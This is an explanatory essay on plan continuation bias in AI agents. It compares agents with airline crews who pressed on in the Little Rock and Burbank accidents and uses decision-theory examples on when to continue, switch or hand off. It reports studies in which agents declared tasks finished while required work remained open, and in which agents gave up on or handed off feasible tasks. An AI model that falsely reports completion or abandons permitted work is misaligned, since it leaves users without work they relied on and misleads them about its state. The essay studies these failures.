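# Plan continuation bias in autonomous AI agents

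## What plan continuation bias is and how an AI agent follows a plan

Plan continuation bias is a deep-rooted tendency to keep to the original plan "even when changing circumstances require a new plan" (Berman and Dismukes, 2006). *Pressing the Approach*, the Flight Safety Foundation article that gives this definition, reports on a NASA study of 19 airline accidents and links the bias to what pilots call "press-on-itis". The bias may also affect AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step. An agent that is repairing a program or arranging a journey also starts with a plan, and that plan can go out of date halfway through.

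Continuing with a plan is usually right, because plans meet small obstacles and anyone who dropped a plan at each one would never finish anything. Plan continuation bias is a systematic tendency to stay with a plan when the evidence available at the time favours changing course, meaning that an alternative is worth more than the rest of the plan. The evidence has to be judged as it stood at the time, because a bad outcome makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Berman and Dismukes concluded that almost any experienced pilot in the position of the accident crews, knowing only what they knew at each moment, would have been vulnerable to similar decisions. Those crews received information in fragments, some of them ambiguous, while they were busy flying.

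For pilots, the two authors attribute the bias to a combination of organisational pressure, the limits of human attention and memory, and incomplete information. Applied to a model, "bias" describes a pattern of choices, which researchers can measure by counting, and does not imply feelings or motives. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to work out a hidden rule over several turns. At each turn, an agent could propose a test that fitted its current guess or one that did not. The researchers used the ratio between the two to measure confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support rather than refutation. Models that favoured tests fitting their own guess tended to work out fewer of the rules.

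### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers put it inside a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions, history and limits. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a tool call, such as a request to run a search or edit a file. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the history, which the model reads before writing its next call. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with incomplete information, describes running a model repeatedly over a growing text log as the working template for agents.

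The history after step $t$ is $H_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t)$, where $x$ is the task, $a_i$ is the agent's $i$-th action and $o_i$ is the result of that action. The agent chooses $a_{t+1}$ based on $H_t$. The full record of actions and results in one run is called its trajectory.

In a simple harness, the history is the agent's only record of its past, so an experimenter can write one for it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, filled an agent's history with up to ten search steps it had never taken, using the results the search tool would have returned, before the agent made its first real move. The history also contains everything that happened but no running assessment of the situation, so the agent has to work out afresh from raw text whether its plan is still sound. *Belief-State Engine* attributes the template's weakness to this lack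 of a "sufficient statistic", a summary that keeps everything in the history that bears on the present state. That diagnosis is contested. The more common one is that language models lack a model of the world or a reliable estimate of their own uncertainty.

An agent may write its plan as a list at the start, which then stays in its history. Often there is no list, and the plan is implicit in a series of actions that follow the same approach. An observer then has to infer a change of plan from the actions. Xiao and Yu label every document in their test collections by its line of enquiry. They count a change of strategy when at least one search returns a majority of documents from the line that leads to the answer.

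A plan, written or implicit, can persist simply because nothing in the agent's loop prompts a review. Berman and Dismukes observe that overloaded crews often respond to events as they occur and stop asking "Is this going to work out?" An agent that chooses each step by its immediate value does something similar. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) model such an agent as a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest immediate score and ignores where it leads. They prove that for any number $M$, however large, there is a task of two or more steps in which this policy earns nothing while the best path earns at least $M$. This can happen when the action with the higher immediate score leads to a dead end and the other action leads to all the reward. In some such tasks, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best path.

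A worst-case proof cannot establish how often this happens. Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had to answer questions by navigating a graph of linked facts. When the model chose step by step, it typically left the correct path within the first few decisions and rarely returned. When the researchers forced a correct first move, the step-by-step strategy did as well as one that looked ahead. Far stronger models have appeared since, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. It is still worth remembering the mechanism, in which a model commits to a path early and extends it with one reasonable-looking step after another.

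Each run has a step budget, the number of actions an agent may take before the harness ends the run. Xiao and Yu allowed between 3 and 12 tool calls for looking up an answer in a collection of 19 to 29 very short documents. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 80 steps to repair faulty programs. That was ample for ordinary work, since 98.5% of the runs with no obstacle, or with one that cleared on a retry, finished within the budget.

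An agent in the coding experiment could end a run by declaring the task complete, and could add that it had been unable to verify the result. In one version of the experiment it could also make a handoff, which meant stopping and passing the task to a human with a report on what stood in the way and what help the agent needed. If it did neither, the harness cut the run off at step 80, or earlier after three replies in a row without a tool call. Xiao and Yu's agents instead had to answer with whatever they had found when their calls ran out. How a run ends does not show whether it succeeded. An agent can declare completion when the program still fails, and a handoff may be the best possible result if the files that need editing are locked and only an administrator can unlock them.

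### A short run

Suppose an airline cancels a traveller's Wednesday evening flight from Manchester to Vienna. The traveller asks an agent to get them there by midnight for under £400. The agent can search for flights, book and cancel them, and send messages, and it can take at most 30 steps.

The agent finds a connection through Frankfurt on two separate tickets. It writes a short plan: buy the ticket to Frankfurt, buy the ticket from Frankfurt to Vienna, and tell the hotel to expect a late arrival. It pays £120 for the first ticket, which is non-refundable. At step 5 it tries to buy the second ticket, and the booking system returns an error.

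The agent tries again, which is sensible at this point because booking systems can fail briefly and then recover. The same error comes back. At step 7 the agent looks up the flight and finds that it is full and that the next one lands on Thursday morning. This is counter-evidence, which means information that counts against the current plan or the belief behind it.

The agent could continue with the plan by looking for another evening flight out of Frankfurt. It could change the plan by leaving the Frankfurt ticket unused and searching from other airports. A direct flight from Birmingham at £230 would still keep the total within the limit. Or it could stop and tell the traveller what it has bought, what it has ruled out and what they need to decide. The £120 is a sunk cost, meaning that no later choice can recover it.

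One more search out of Frankfurt takes one step and might work. A dozen variations on that search would take a dozen steps, and by then the seats from Birmingham may be gone too. If the agent is still searching at step 30, the harness stops it, and the traveller has a ticket to Frankfurt but no way to reach Vienna.

Thirty steps is a short run by current standards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can manage by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. The doubling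 time is more certain than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of human time were wrong by as much as individual people's times differ.

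Longer tasks leave more time for circumstances to change, and the agent has more finished work in its history when they do. Problems may also go unnoticed for longer. A traveller waiting for a booking will notice within minutes that something has gone wrong, but someone who hands over a day's work may not look until the next morning. METR's time horizon trend measures success, so it doesn't show how the failed runs fail. Agents might continue with a plan that no longer works, give up too soon, or lack the competence to do the task, and only experiments designed for the purpose can separate these causes.

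### Three possible causes

An observer of the failed trip to Vienna would see only that the agent kept searching for flights out of Frankfurt. That behavior could have at least three causes.

An agent may keep to its plan because of the work it has already done. By step 20 the history contains a paid ticket to Frankfurt and a long series of Frankfurt searches, and that record may make another Frankfurt search more likely. The human counterpart is escalation of commitment, which means investing more in a failing course because of what one has already invested. A long history might also make an agent's choices worse whatever it contains, so Xiao and Yu compared two invented histories of the same shape and nearly the same length. One contained ten steps along a dead end, and the other contained ten steps of irrelevant searching. If $p_D$ is the share of runs that switch to the productive line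 after the dead-end history, and $p_N$ is the share that switch after the neutral one, then $p_N - p_D$ is the effect of the dead end itself, with the effect of length removed.

Another possibility is that the agent misses the evidence. Perhaps every search it wrote included the word "Frankfurt", so the Birmingham flight never came up, or the flight came up and the agent never opened the listing. It may also have opened the listing and given it too little weight. In the first two cases, its decision could be reasonable given what it had read, and the fault lies in what it chose to look at. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), which tested four models on problems that took 2 to 30 actions to solve, found that agents that could inspect the current state did not do so and committed to actions that were impossible or potentially dangerous.

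An agent may also have the evidence and not act on it. Its history shows that the flight is full, and it may even have written this in its own notes, but its next call tries again to book a seat. Chen and colleagues call this the evidence-action gap. To measure it, they mark the step in each trajectory, $t^*$, at which the results so far are enough to establish what is wrong and what the agent can still do about it. A first error is rarely enough. If a program needs a missing software package, for example, the failed import counts only as first contact with the problem, and $t^*$ comes once an attempt to install or download the package has also failed. Where only outside help can clear the obstacle, continuing to work on the plan after $t^*$ is over-persistence. Stopping before $t^*$ risks premature abandonment, which means giving up a plan that could still have worked. $t^*$ establishes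 only that the evidence was in the history, not that the model drew the right conclusion from it. The trajectory alone may not show whether the agent discounted a fact or accepted it and continued anyway.

A single run can have more than one of these causes, and each needs a different fix. A better search tool might help an agent that never opened the right page, but clearing old work out of its history would not. The search tool would not help an agent that had already read that the flight was full.

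## What accident and incident reports show about pilots who press on

Airline accidents leave an unusually full record of people staying with a plan too long. Two recorders on the aircraft preserve what the crew heard, said and did, second by second, much as a trajectory does for an agent. Investigators can compare what the pilots knew at each moment with what they did next. Researchers who study plan continuation bias have repeatedly examined two American landings, at Little Rock in 1999 and at Burbank in 2000.

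### Little Rock, 1999

The FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, hosts the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the loss of American Airlines flight 1420. The flight left Dallas/Fort Worth at about 22:40 on 1 June, more than two hours late, with 145 people aboard. At 22:54 the airline's dispatcher warned the crew about thunderstorms near Little Rock and suggested that they hurry to arrive before the storms, which became the plan. The aircraft had enough fuel to wait or divert, but the first officer later told investigators that the pilots never discussed doing either.

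At 23:34 the controller at Little Rock reported a thunderstorm north-west of the airport and gusts of 44 knots. The crew thought the storm was about 15 miles from the airport and that they had some time. The NTSB judged that they could reasonably have believed this. Weather data collected after the accident showed that heavy rain had reached the airport by about 23:38, a minute before the first officer told the controller that the storm was farther away than the tower thought.

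At 23:39:45 the controller issued a windshear alert, a warning that the wind was changing sharply over a short distance. The crew asked to land from the other direction, on runway 4R, to face into the wind. This was sensible, but the new route turned the aircraft away from the airport. Its weather radar scans only ahead, so for about seven minutes the pilots did not know exactly where the storm was. In that time the controller reported that a second part of the storm was moving through. The pilots accepted a short visual approach to save time, although the captain could not see the runway and relied on the first officer to point it out. When cloud hid the airport at 23:44, they switched to an instrument approach, which follows radio signals down to the runway.

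The crew revised the plan twice, both times changing only how they would land. Dismukes (2009), in *Human Error or System Error*, points out that they discussed whether landing was legal but never whether to continue the approach.

At 23:46:52 the controller reported heavy rain and visibility of less than a mile, and the captain remarked that they were "goin' right into this". Sixteen seconds later the controller gave the wind as 30 knots from 350 degrees, gusting to 45. The first officer read it back as 45 knots from 030 degrees, and the controller did not catch the mistake. The error mattered because the airline limited the crosswind, the part of the wind that blows across the runway. For a wind of speed $w$ from direction $\theta$ and a runway pointing in direction $r$, the crosswind is

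$$c = w\,|\sin(\theta - r)|.$$

Runway 4R has a heading of roughly 40 degrees, so the real wind gave a crosswind of about 23 knots, with gusts to 34. The limit in that visibility was 15 knots. The misread wind would have given a crosswind of less than 10 knots, and the NTSB concluded that the crew probably did not realise they had exceeded a limit.

A second windshear alert at 23:47:53 again gave the wind direction as 350 degrees. The NTSB judged that the crew should have recognised then that they could not continue. The captain responded by adding 20 knots to the approach speed. Visibility along the runway then fell to 1,600 feet, which cut the crosswind limit to 10 knots. Federal rules still allowed an aircraft already on final approach to descend to 200 feet before deciding whether to land. At 23:49 the captain called the situation "a can of worms". The aircraft drifted right at about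 400 feet, and the first officer reported saying "go around", but not very strongly. The aircraft touched down at 23:50:20.

Neither pilot had armed the spoilers, wing panels that rise at touchdown and shift the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. The aircraft slid off the end of the runway and hit a lighting structure, and the captain and ten passengers died. The NTSB called the failure of the spoilers to deploy the single most important reason the crew could not stop in time. With the spoilers up and reverse thrust held at the recommended level, the same braking would have stopped the aircraft about 700 feet before the end of the runway. Pressing on was therefore not enough to cause the crash by itself, but it crowded the last minutes with work, and the pilots left a routine checklist unfinished.

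### Burbank, 2000

The crew of Southwest Airlines flight 1455 had good visibility and a more obvious problem. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Accident Brief* (2002), the flight left Las Vegas more than two hours late on 5 March. At 18:04 a controller told the crew to fly at 230 knots or more so that they would stay in sequence with other traffic. Forty seconds later the first officer worked out a target landing speed of 138 knots.

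The controller cleared the flight for a visual approach at 18:08:19. Under US procedures that clearance cancelled the speed instruction, but the controller did not mention this. The crew did not use the speed brakes or flaps until more than a minute later. The controller had also brought them onto the final approach only about 8 nautical miles from the runway. In a sample of 16 other aircraft arriving from the same side, 12 had joined between 9 and 15 miles out. The captain noticed a 20-knot tailwind on a cockpit display, but the pilots did not discuss it.

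The aircraft was now so high that it had to descend at an angle of about 7 degrees instead of the typical 3. Southwest's procedures required a stable approach by 1,000 feet above the ground. At that height, according to the Flight Safety Foundation article by Berman and Dismukes, flight 1455 was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. From 18:10:24 an automatic voice warned continuously of the sink rate, and 20 seconds later the warning changed to "pull up". The captain asked for a flap setting that the aircraft's safety mechanism blocks at high speed, and added "it won't go, I know that". The first officer pointed at the airspeed indicator but made none of the spoken callouts that the airline required. The aircraft touched down at 182 knots, broke through a fence and stopped on a city street near a petrol station. Everyone survived, but two passengers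 were seriously injured.

The NTSB found that the controller had left the crew with no safe option except a go-around, but that was harder to see from the cockpit. The pilots knew they were high and fast, but they had to estimate whether they could lose enough speed and height in time. Berman and Dismukes explain that no airline cockpit display uses an aircraft's speed and height to project where it will stop.

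What the crew believed is unclear from their interviews. The captain agreed that he had been outside the company's limits at 500 feet, said that he had become "fixated on the runway", and could not explain why he had not gone around. He remembered the sink-rate warning but not the order to pull up. The first officer told investigators that he felt the approach was stable, but also that it had looked outside the limits and that he had kept quiet because the captain seemed to be correcting it.

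*'Inappropriate'* (Werfelman, 2022) describes a similar, later accident in which a Southwest crew continued an approach to Burbank despite an 11-knot tailwind and reports of wind shear, and could not stop in time.

### How often the pattern appears in accident files

Both landings are among the 19 accidents in the NASA study, and Berman and Dismukes found the bias apparent in at least nine of the 19. They also cite a Flight Safety Foundation task force that found press-on-itis in 42 percent of the accidents and incidents it reviewed.

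The NTSB reviewed 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part, and identified 302 errors. It classed 232 as primary and the other 70 as failures by one pilot to monitor or challenge another's error. Of the primary errors, 51 were "tactical decision" errors, a category that includes failing to change a course of action after a signal to do so. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, note that such errors contributed to 25 of the 37 accidents. They found a common pattern in these cases, in which the crew continued with the original plan when conditions suggested that another course might be more prudent. Not every tactical error fits this pattern, so it occurred in at most 25 of the accidents.

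The NTSB's report on a later Southwest accident gives a higher figure, citing a review by human factors researchers that attributes about 75 percent of accidents to plan continuation errors. If that review covered the same 37 accidents, the figure cannot be a share of all accidents, because tactical errors of every kind contributed to only 68 percent of them. It may be a share of the decision errors.

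None of these percentages measures how dangerous it is to press on. For that, one would also need to know how often crews press on and land safely. Continuing multiplies the odds of an accident by

$$\frac{P(\text{continued} \mid \text{accident})}{P(\text{continued} \mid \text{safe landing})}.$$

Accident files can show how many of the crews in accidents had continued in doubtful conditions, but not how many crews continued in the same conditions and landed safely. If half of the crews in each group had continued, continuing would have made no difference to the risk of an accident. Orasanu and Martin concede in a note that they cannot know how often pilots continued in very similar circumstances without harm.

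### Why pilots continue

Dismukes says researchers are still studying the causes of the bias. Organisational pressure is likely one of them. Airlines want flights to be punctual and economical as well as safe, and pilots absorb all of these goals. Berman and Dismukes think pilots give too much weight to schedule and cost when a company words its safety procedures as suggestions. American Airlines gave its crews only general advice on avoiding storms and left captains to decide how far an approach could stray from the correct path. Both flights were running late, although the NTSB found no evidence that the lengthening working day influenced the Little Rock crew's decision to continue.

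Experience can make the problem worse. Most pilots who deviate from a rule land safely, and each success makes the next deviation seem less risky. Orasanu and Martin borrow the term "frequency gambling" for relying on what has worked before. A go-around is also sure to use extra time and fuel, while continuing carries only a very small chance of disaster, and people often take such a gamble to avoid a sure loss.

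Other proposed causes concern how pilots take in information. Someone who expects a situation to be normal is less likely to notice signs that it isn't, which Berman and Dismukes call expectation bias. Scattered evidence makes this worse, because people can hold only a few items in working memory and lose them quickly. Dismukes counts nine pieces of information in the first windshear alert at Little Rock and puts the average limit of working memory at seven. The pilots received several more wind reports over the next ten minutes, and to see the trend they had to remember and compare them while flying.

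A crew that continues a difficult approach has more to do in less time. They become too busy to review the plan and carry on by default, which adds to their workload. Dismukes calls this a catch-22 because pilots are least able to think strategically when they most need to.

Rosser (2025), in *Plan Continuation Error and the Five Hazardous Attitudes*, places more of the responsibility on the pilots' characters. Rosser uses the Little Rock crew as an example of "invulnerability", the belief that accidents happen to other people, and the Burbank crew as an example of "anti-authority", a disregard for rules. The argument about Little Rock assumes that the crew knew the crosswind was over the limit. The NTSB concluded that they did not know this when they first exceeded the limit, because the wind had been misread. Colleagues described the captain as conservative and professional, and a pilot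 who had flown with the Burbank captain said that he followed company procedures. These descriptions do not rule out a lapse on the day, but it is circular to explain an accident by an attitude inferred from that accident.

### Misjudging the situation or choosing the wrong action

Orasanu and Martin divide a pilot's decision into two parts. The pilot first assesses what the problem is, how great the risk is and how much time remains, and then chooses a course of action. A crew can misjudge the situation and choose an action that would have been sensible if their assessment had been right, or they can assess the situation correctly and still choose badly. Martin, Davison and colleagues (1999), in *Identifying Error Inducing Contexts in Aviation*, keep this division and argue that designers of decision aids need to know which features of a situation lead crews into error.

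Errors in assessing a situation are easier to identify than errors in choosing what to do, because there is in principle a right answer about, for example, where a storm is. Whether a choice was wrong depends on the kind of decision. Some situations have a prescribed response, such as going around when an approach is outside the limits, and failing to make it is clearly an error. Others offer several options with real trade-offs, such as two alternative airports. Sometimes there is no ready option, and the crew has to invent one. In these last two cases, an investigator may only be able to show that the crew ignored an available option or did not think through the consequences.

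The misread wind at Little Rock was an error of assessment. At Burbank the captain knew he was too fast, and the company's rule specified what to do, so his decision looks more like a wrong choice of action. It could still have begun with an error of assessment if he believed he could slow down in time. The recordings don't establish whether he believed this.

This division resembles the one between an agent that misses evidence and one that has the evidence but does not act on it. It has no separate category for the influence of past effort. A crew's investment in an approach could make them read the signs too hopefully, or make them reluctant to abandon it even when they read the signs correctly.

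### Flights that did not end in accidents

Radar records can show some of the safe flights that accident files leave out. The Little Rock accident report summarises an MIT study of aircraft arriving in the Dallas/Fort Worth area on nine stormy days in 1997. In 63 hours of combined weather and flight data, the researchers found 1,952 encounters between an aircraft and a storm cell. Pilots flew through the cell in 1,310 of them, or 67 percent. Crews therefore often flew through storms near an airport without having an accident.

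Pilots were much more likely to fly through a storm near their destination. They flew through in 26 percent of encounters with strong to intense storms more than 25 kilometres away from it. Within 25 kilometres, they flew through 90 percent of the time, mostly regardless of the storm's intensity. Pilots were also more likely to fly through after dark, when following another aircraft, or when more than 15 minutes late.

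The jump from 26 to 90 percent may occur because pilots hold to a plan more tightly as they near its end. It could also occur because aircraft close to an airport have less room to turn, or because busy crews have less time to look for another route. The researchers had no information from the pilots about their reasons. A simulator experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning pilots to meet the same storm early or late in a flight, while keeping the available escape routes and workload the same. The MIT study observed ordinary traffic, so it could not control when pilots met a storm, what escape routes they had, or how busy they were.

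Crews regularly make landings like the one at Burbank without harm, which makes the accident crew look less exceptional. Dismukes cites an analysis of 16,000 airline approaches in which 1 percent, or about 160, came in too high or too fast and were unstable, but the crews landed anyway.

Another source is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a database of incident reports that crews submit voluntarily. Ross and Tomko (2021), in *Go-Around Noncompliance During Unstabilized Approaches and Landings in Commercial Aviation*, searched it for reports of unstable approaches by US airlines between 2012 and 2016 in which analysts had recorded a human factor. They found 444 and drew a random sample of 95. The crew continued to land in about 63 percent of these and went around in about 37 percent.

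Ross and Tomko then tested whether nine human factors, including fatigue, workload and time pressure, could predict which crews would land. None had a statistically significant effect, and neither did all nine together. Poor situational awareness, meaning a faulty grasp of what was happening, came closest. Crews with this problem had 2.9 times the odds of landing, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.95 to 8.9, which includes 1, the value for no effect. For fatigue, the interval ran from 0.27 to 4.3. Intervals this wide mean that the sample was too small to rule out even large effects.

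Go-arounds are also overrepresented in the sample, perhaps because pilots are more willing to report an approach they broke off than one they should have broken off. The Flight Safety Foundation estimates that crews go around in 3 to 5 percent of unstable approaches, and the rate in these reports was at least seven times as high. This imbalance means the database cannot show how often pilots press on. Comparisons within it could also mislead if crews who landed and filed a report differ from those who landed and did not file one.

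Accident reports are also open to hindsight bias, because investigators can plot the storm and the aircraft on a single map that the pilots didn't have. The outcome is also a poor guide to the quality of the decision, because it depends partly on luck. Orasanu and Martin give the example of wind shear that one aircraft misses and the next encounters. At Little Rock, a violent downdraught reached the runway less than three minutes after flight 1420 touched down, so the same decision made slightly later could have ended far worse.

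The NTSB partly guarded against this by judging each stage of the Little Rock approach separately. It accepted the crew's early confidence and acknowledged that some other crews might also have continued while manoeuvring towards the airport. It found a clear breach only once the crosswind exceeded the limit. Its firmest criticism rests on a rule that existed before the flight and covers roughly the last three minutes.

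### Which causes could affect software

Fatigue has no obvious counterpart in a language model. The Little Rock pilots had been awake for at least 16 hours. In the NTSB's review of older accidents, crews awake for about 13 hours made 40 percent more errors than crews awake for about 5, though that comparison covers only 12 accidents. The Burbank pilots had slept normally and had been awake for about 10 hours, so people can press on without being exhausted. A model also lacks the bodily stress response that narrows a pilot's attention.

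The limits of pilots' memory apply only partly to agents. A pilot forgets a wind report within moments, while an agent can reread its history, though it still has to connect a result at step 4 with another at step 19. Pilots' expectations could have a closer parallel in the confirmation bias that Jhaveri and colleagues measured in agents.

Organisational pressure could reach an agent through its instructions. A user who demands a finished booking by midnight, or a harness that repeatedly prompts the agent to complete the task, creates a conflict like the one between punctuality and safety. Past success would affect an agent less directly, because an agent usually starts a run with no memory of earlier ones. Training might have a similar effect if it rewarded completed tasks without penalising the risks taken to complete them, though this can't be tested with accident reports.

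Pilots and agents differ most in workload. A pilot has to keep flying while thinking, but many of an agent's tasks pause while the model writes its next step. An agent can still create extra work by continuing, for example by patching one faulty code change with another, and each repair uses steps it could have spent on a different approach.

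## When carrying on is a mistake

Airlines can judge a landing approach against set limits for speed and rate of descent. Most tasks that people give to AI agents have no such limits, so judging whether an agent should have continued takes a more general rule. The standard rule from decision theory is that an agent should continue with its plan only if the expected value of continuing, given all the evidence so far, is greater than that of the best alternative. An option's expected value is the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability. The alternatives may include switching to another plan, pausing to check something, or handing off the task.

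The choice between continuing and switching depends only on what each would bring from now on. Suppose an agent has already spent $C$, and continuing would now bring $V_c$ while switching would bring $V_s$. The totals are $V_c - C$ and $V_s - C$, so $C$ cancels and cannot affect which is larger. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) proves this for an agent that pays for each extra tool it acquires. The agent still has to look beyond its next purchase, because a tool that isn't worth its own cost may lead to another that is worth the cost of both.

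### Moving a database

Suppose an agent is moving a database to a new server. Success is worth 100 and failure costs 60. Ten steps remain, at a cost of 1 each. The agent could instead take a slower, safer route that is worth 60 after all its costs. If $p$ is the probability that the current plan will succeed, continuing is worth

$$100p - 60(1-p) - 10 = 160p - 70.$$

This is more than 60 only if $p$ is above 0.8125. The agent starts with an estimate of 0.95, so it continues.

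The agent then finds that some row counts do not match. This warning is four times as likely if the move will fail as if it will succeed, so by Bayes' rule the agent should divide the odds of success by four, from 19 to 1 to 4.75 to 1. A second warning that is twice as likely if the move will fail halves those odds. This assumes that the warnings are independent given the outcome, meaning that among moves that fail, and likewise among moves that succeed, seeing one warning does not make the other more likely.

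| Evidence considered | Probability of success | Value of continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.950 | 82.0 | Continue |
| First warning | 0.826 | 62.2 | Continue |
| Both warnings together | 0.704 | 42.6 | Switch |
| Second warning alone | 0.905 | 74.8 | Continue |

An agent that judged each warning alone, starting from 0.95 each time, would never switch, even though it weighed every warning correctly and should have dropped the plan. The crew of flight 1420 also received their evidence piece by piece. But if both of the agent's warnings came from the same faulty counting script, the second would add little and continuing could be right.

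### Remaining costs, switching costs and checks

With only two steps left, continuing is worth $160p - 62$, and the threshold falls to 0.7625. An agent that estimates $p$ at 0.78 should switch with ten steps to go but continue with two. Persistence near the end of a task can look like attachment to past work even when the agent continues only because little work remains.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a review of research on people and animals, describes an experiment by Maestripieri and Alleva that separated past effort from future value in mice. Mothers nursed litters of four or eight pups for eight days. The researchers removed four pups from some of the larger litters a few hours before introducing a male intruder. The mothers who had lost pups defended the remaining four no more fiercely than mothers who had nursed only four all along. If past effort had governed their behaviour, they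 should have defended them as fiercely as mothers who still had eight.

Switching has drawbacks too. If the database agent had to undo its work before taking the safe route, and this reduced that route's value by 8, to 52, the threshold would again be 0.7625. An alternative may also have its own risks, as a go-around does for pilots.

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models an agent that can repair a damaged plan, make a new one or give up the goal. How far the damage spreads depends on how the steps connect. In a 30-step plan where every step relies on the one before, breaking one step at random forces the agent to recheck 15.5 steps on average, including the broken one. If the 30 steps form three separate chains of ten, the average is 5.5. Changing the plan is also more disruptive if other people have approved it or made arrangements around it. If making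 a new plan takes no effort, the only reason to keep the old one is that other people rely on it.

Tewari proves that when every revision carries some minimum penalty, the best policy is to tolerate a range of minor damage. Within that range, the agent should carry on with a plan it would not choose if starting fresh. Each repair may also make the plan harder to run, and if the difficulty grows large enough, the agent should rebuild. These results show that such persistence can be correct under the model's assumptions, but not how often real agents are right to persist.

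The agent may also be able to find out more before it decides. Suppose a test run would show for certain whether the database move will work. After the first warning, the agent could run the test, then continue if the result is good and take the safe route if it is bad. This plan is worth 84.8 before subtracting the resources the test uses, compared with 62.2 for continuing untested, so the test is worth running if those resources are worth no more than 22.6. Before any warning, the test would add only 6.5. Continuing after one warning is therefore the right choice only if no good check is available that uses a reasonable amount of resources.

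A check is worth making only if its result could change the decision. If damage is predictably so severe that replanning is always better, Tewari notes, the agent should replan without measuring the damage first. The same principle applies to asking the user a question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built agents that ask only when the expected gain exceeds the effort of answering. Across four kinds of task, including flight booking, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask.

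### Stopping too late and stopping too early

Persisting too long and giving up too early are opposite errors, so an agent can do well on a test for only one of them by making the other. Chen and colleagues therefore included some obstacles that only outside help could clear and others that cleared on a retry. An agent that always handed off at the first error, or never handed off at all, would fail some of the tasks.

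Both errors occur in practice. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026), two small models had to find things in images, and giving up or answering too soon accounted for 75 percent of one model's failures and 85 percent of the other's. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, recorded 1,053 incomplete runs. In 71 percent, the agent declared that it had finished while required work was still open, and only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. Some of these agents may have failed to check their work and wrongly judged the case complete, rather than deciding to give up.

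Models also differ in whether they persist too long or switch too early. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which players fill nets and can abandon one goal for another. The researchers measured how valuable switching had to be before a player was equally likely to switch or stay. A value below zero meant that the player switched too early. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people do, while other models ranged from one extreme to the other. Qwen still completed fewer goals than people did, possibly because it chose badly after abandoning a goal.

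For handoffs, DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from two costs. If a wrong action costs $c_w$ and a handoff costs $c_h$ in a person's time, acting costs $(1-p)c_w$ on average. The agent should therefore act only if

$$p > 1 - \frac{c_h}{c_w}.$$

If an error is four times as bad as a handoff, a model should hand off when its chance of being right is below 75 percent. The researchers asked eight models to make predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model handed off half the time. It ranged from 53 percent to more than 100 percent. A figure above 100 percent means that the model would hand off more often than not even if it was certain to be right. The basic prompt did not say how bad an error or a handoff would be, so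 neither extreme was wrong in itself, but no single weighting of the two could justify both extremes.

The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of the conditions tested. They were making single predictions, which are simpler than a plan with many steps, but an error in estimating $p$ has the same effect in both cases. After both warnings in the database example, an agent that overestimated its chances by 11 percentage points would continue when it should switch.

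Making an agent more likely to stop on impossible tasks can also make it give up on feasible ones. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, searched for harness settings that made an agent stop on impossible tasks, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent wrongly gave up on 4.4 percent of feasible command-line tasks when the settings were chosen using impossible tasks alone, compared with 0.7 percent when they were chosen using both kinds of task. On a set of 32 feasible retail tasks, the settings chosen using impossible tasks alone cut the number completed from 19 to 9, though each task was run only once and the agent may have failed some without giving up.

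### Bad outcomes, single errors and bias

With no warnings, the database agent should continue, even though about one such run in 20 will fail. After both warnings it should switch, although continuing would still succeed in about seven runs out of ten. The outcome of one run is therefore weak evidence of whether the agent decided well, but observers often rely on it. Doody's *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* cites experiments in which people judged decisions by their results even when they knew exactly what the decision-maker had known.

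Software that learns from results can go wrong in the same way. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a controller that chooses at each turn whether an agent should act, gather evidence, ask the user or hand off. The researchers trained it by trying each option from the same point and recording what happened. They proved that with one trial per option, a worse option can rank above a better one by chance.

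An agent is biased towards continuing if its errors lean that way over many comparable decisions. A single mistaken decision is not a bias. An agent whose estimates of $p$ are merely noisy will make errors in both directions, sometimes continuing when it should switch and sometimes switching when it should continue. The agent that judges each warning alone is biased by this definition, although the work it has already done doesn't influence its decisions.

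### Hard cases

Sometimes an agent ignores strong evidence against its plan and still succeeds. If the evidence favoured switching, the agent made a mistake and was lucky. But repeated successes may mean the observer misjudged the odds. If agents succeed nine times out of ten in cases where the observer put $p$ at 0.7, the observer should correct the estimate before calling them biased.

A user may also tell the agent to finish the database move tonight whatever happens. If the job is worthless to the user tomorrow, the slow route is no longer worth 60, and an agent that continues is following the user's priorities, so any mistake is the user's. But the instruction is a poor guide when something happens that the user did not foresee, such as signs that the move will destroy records. If the user is available, asking takes little time and could prevent a large loss.

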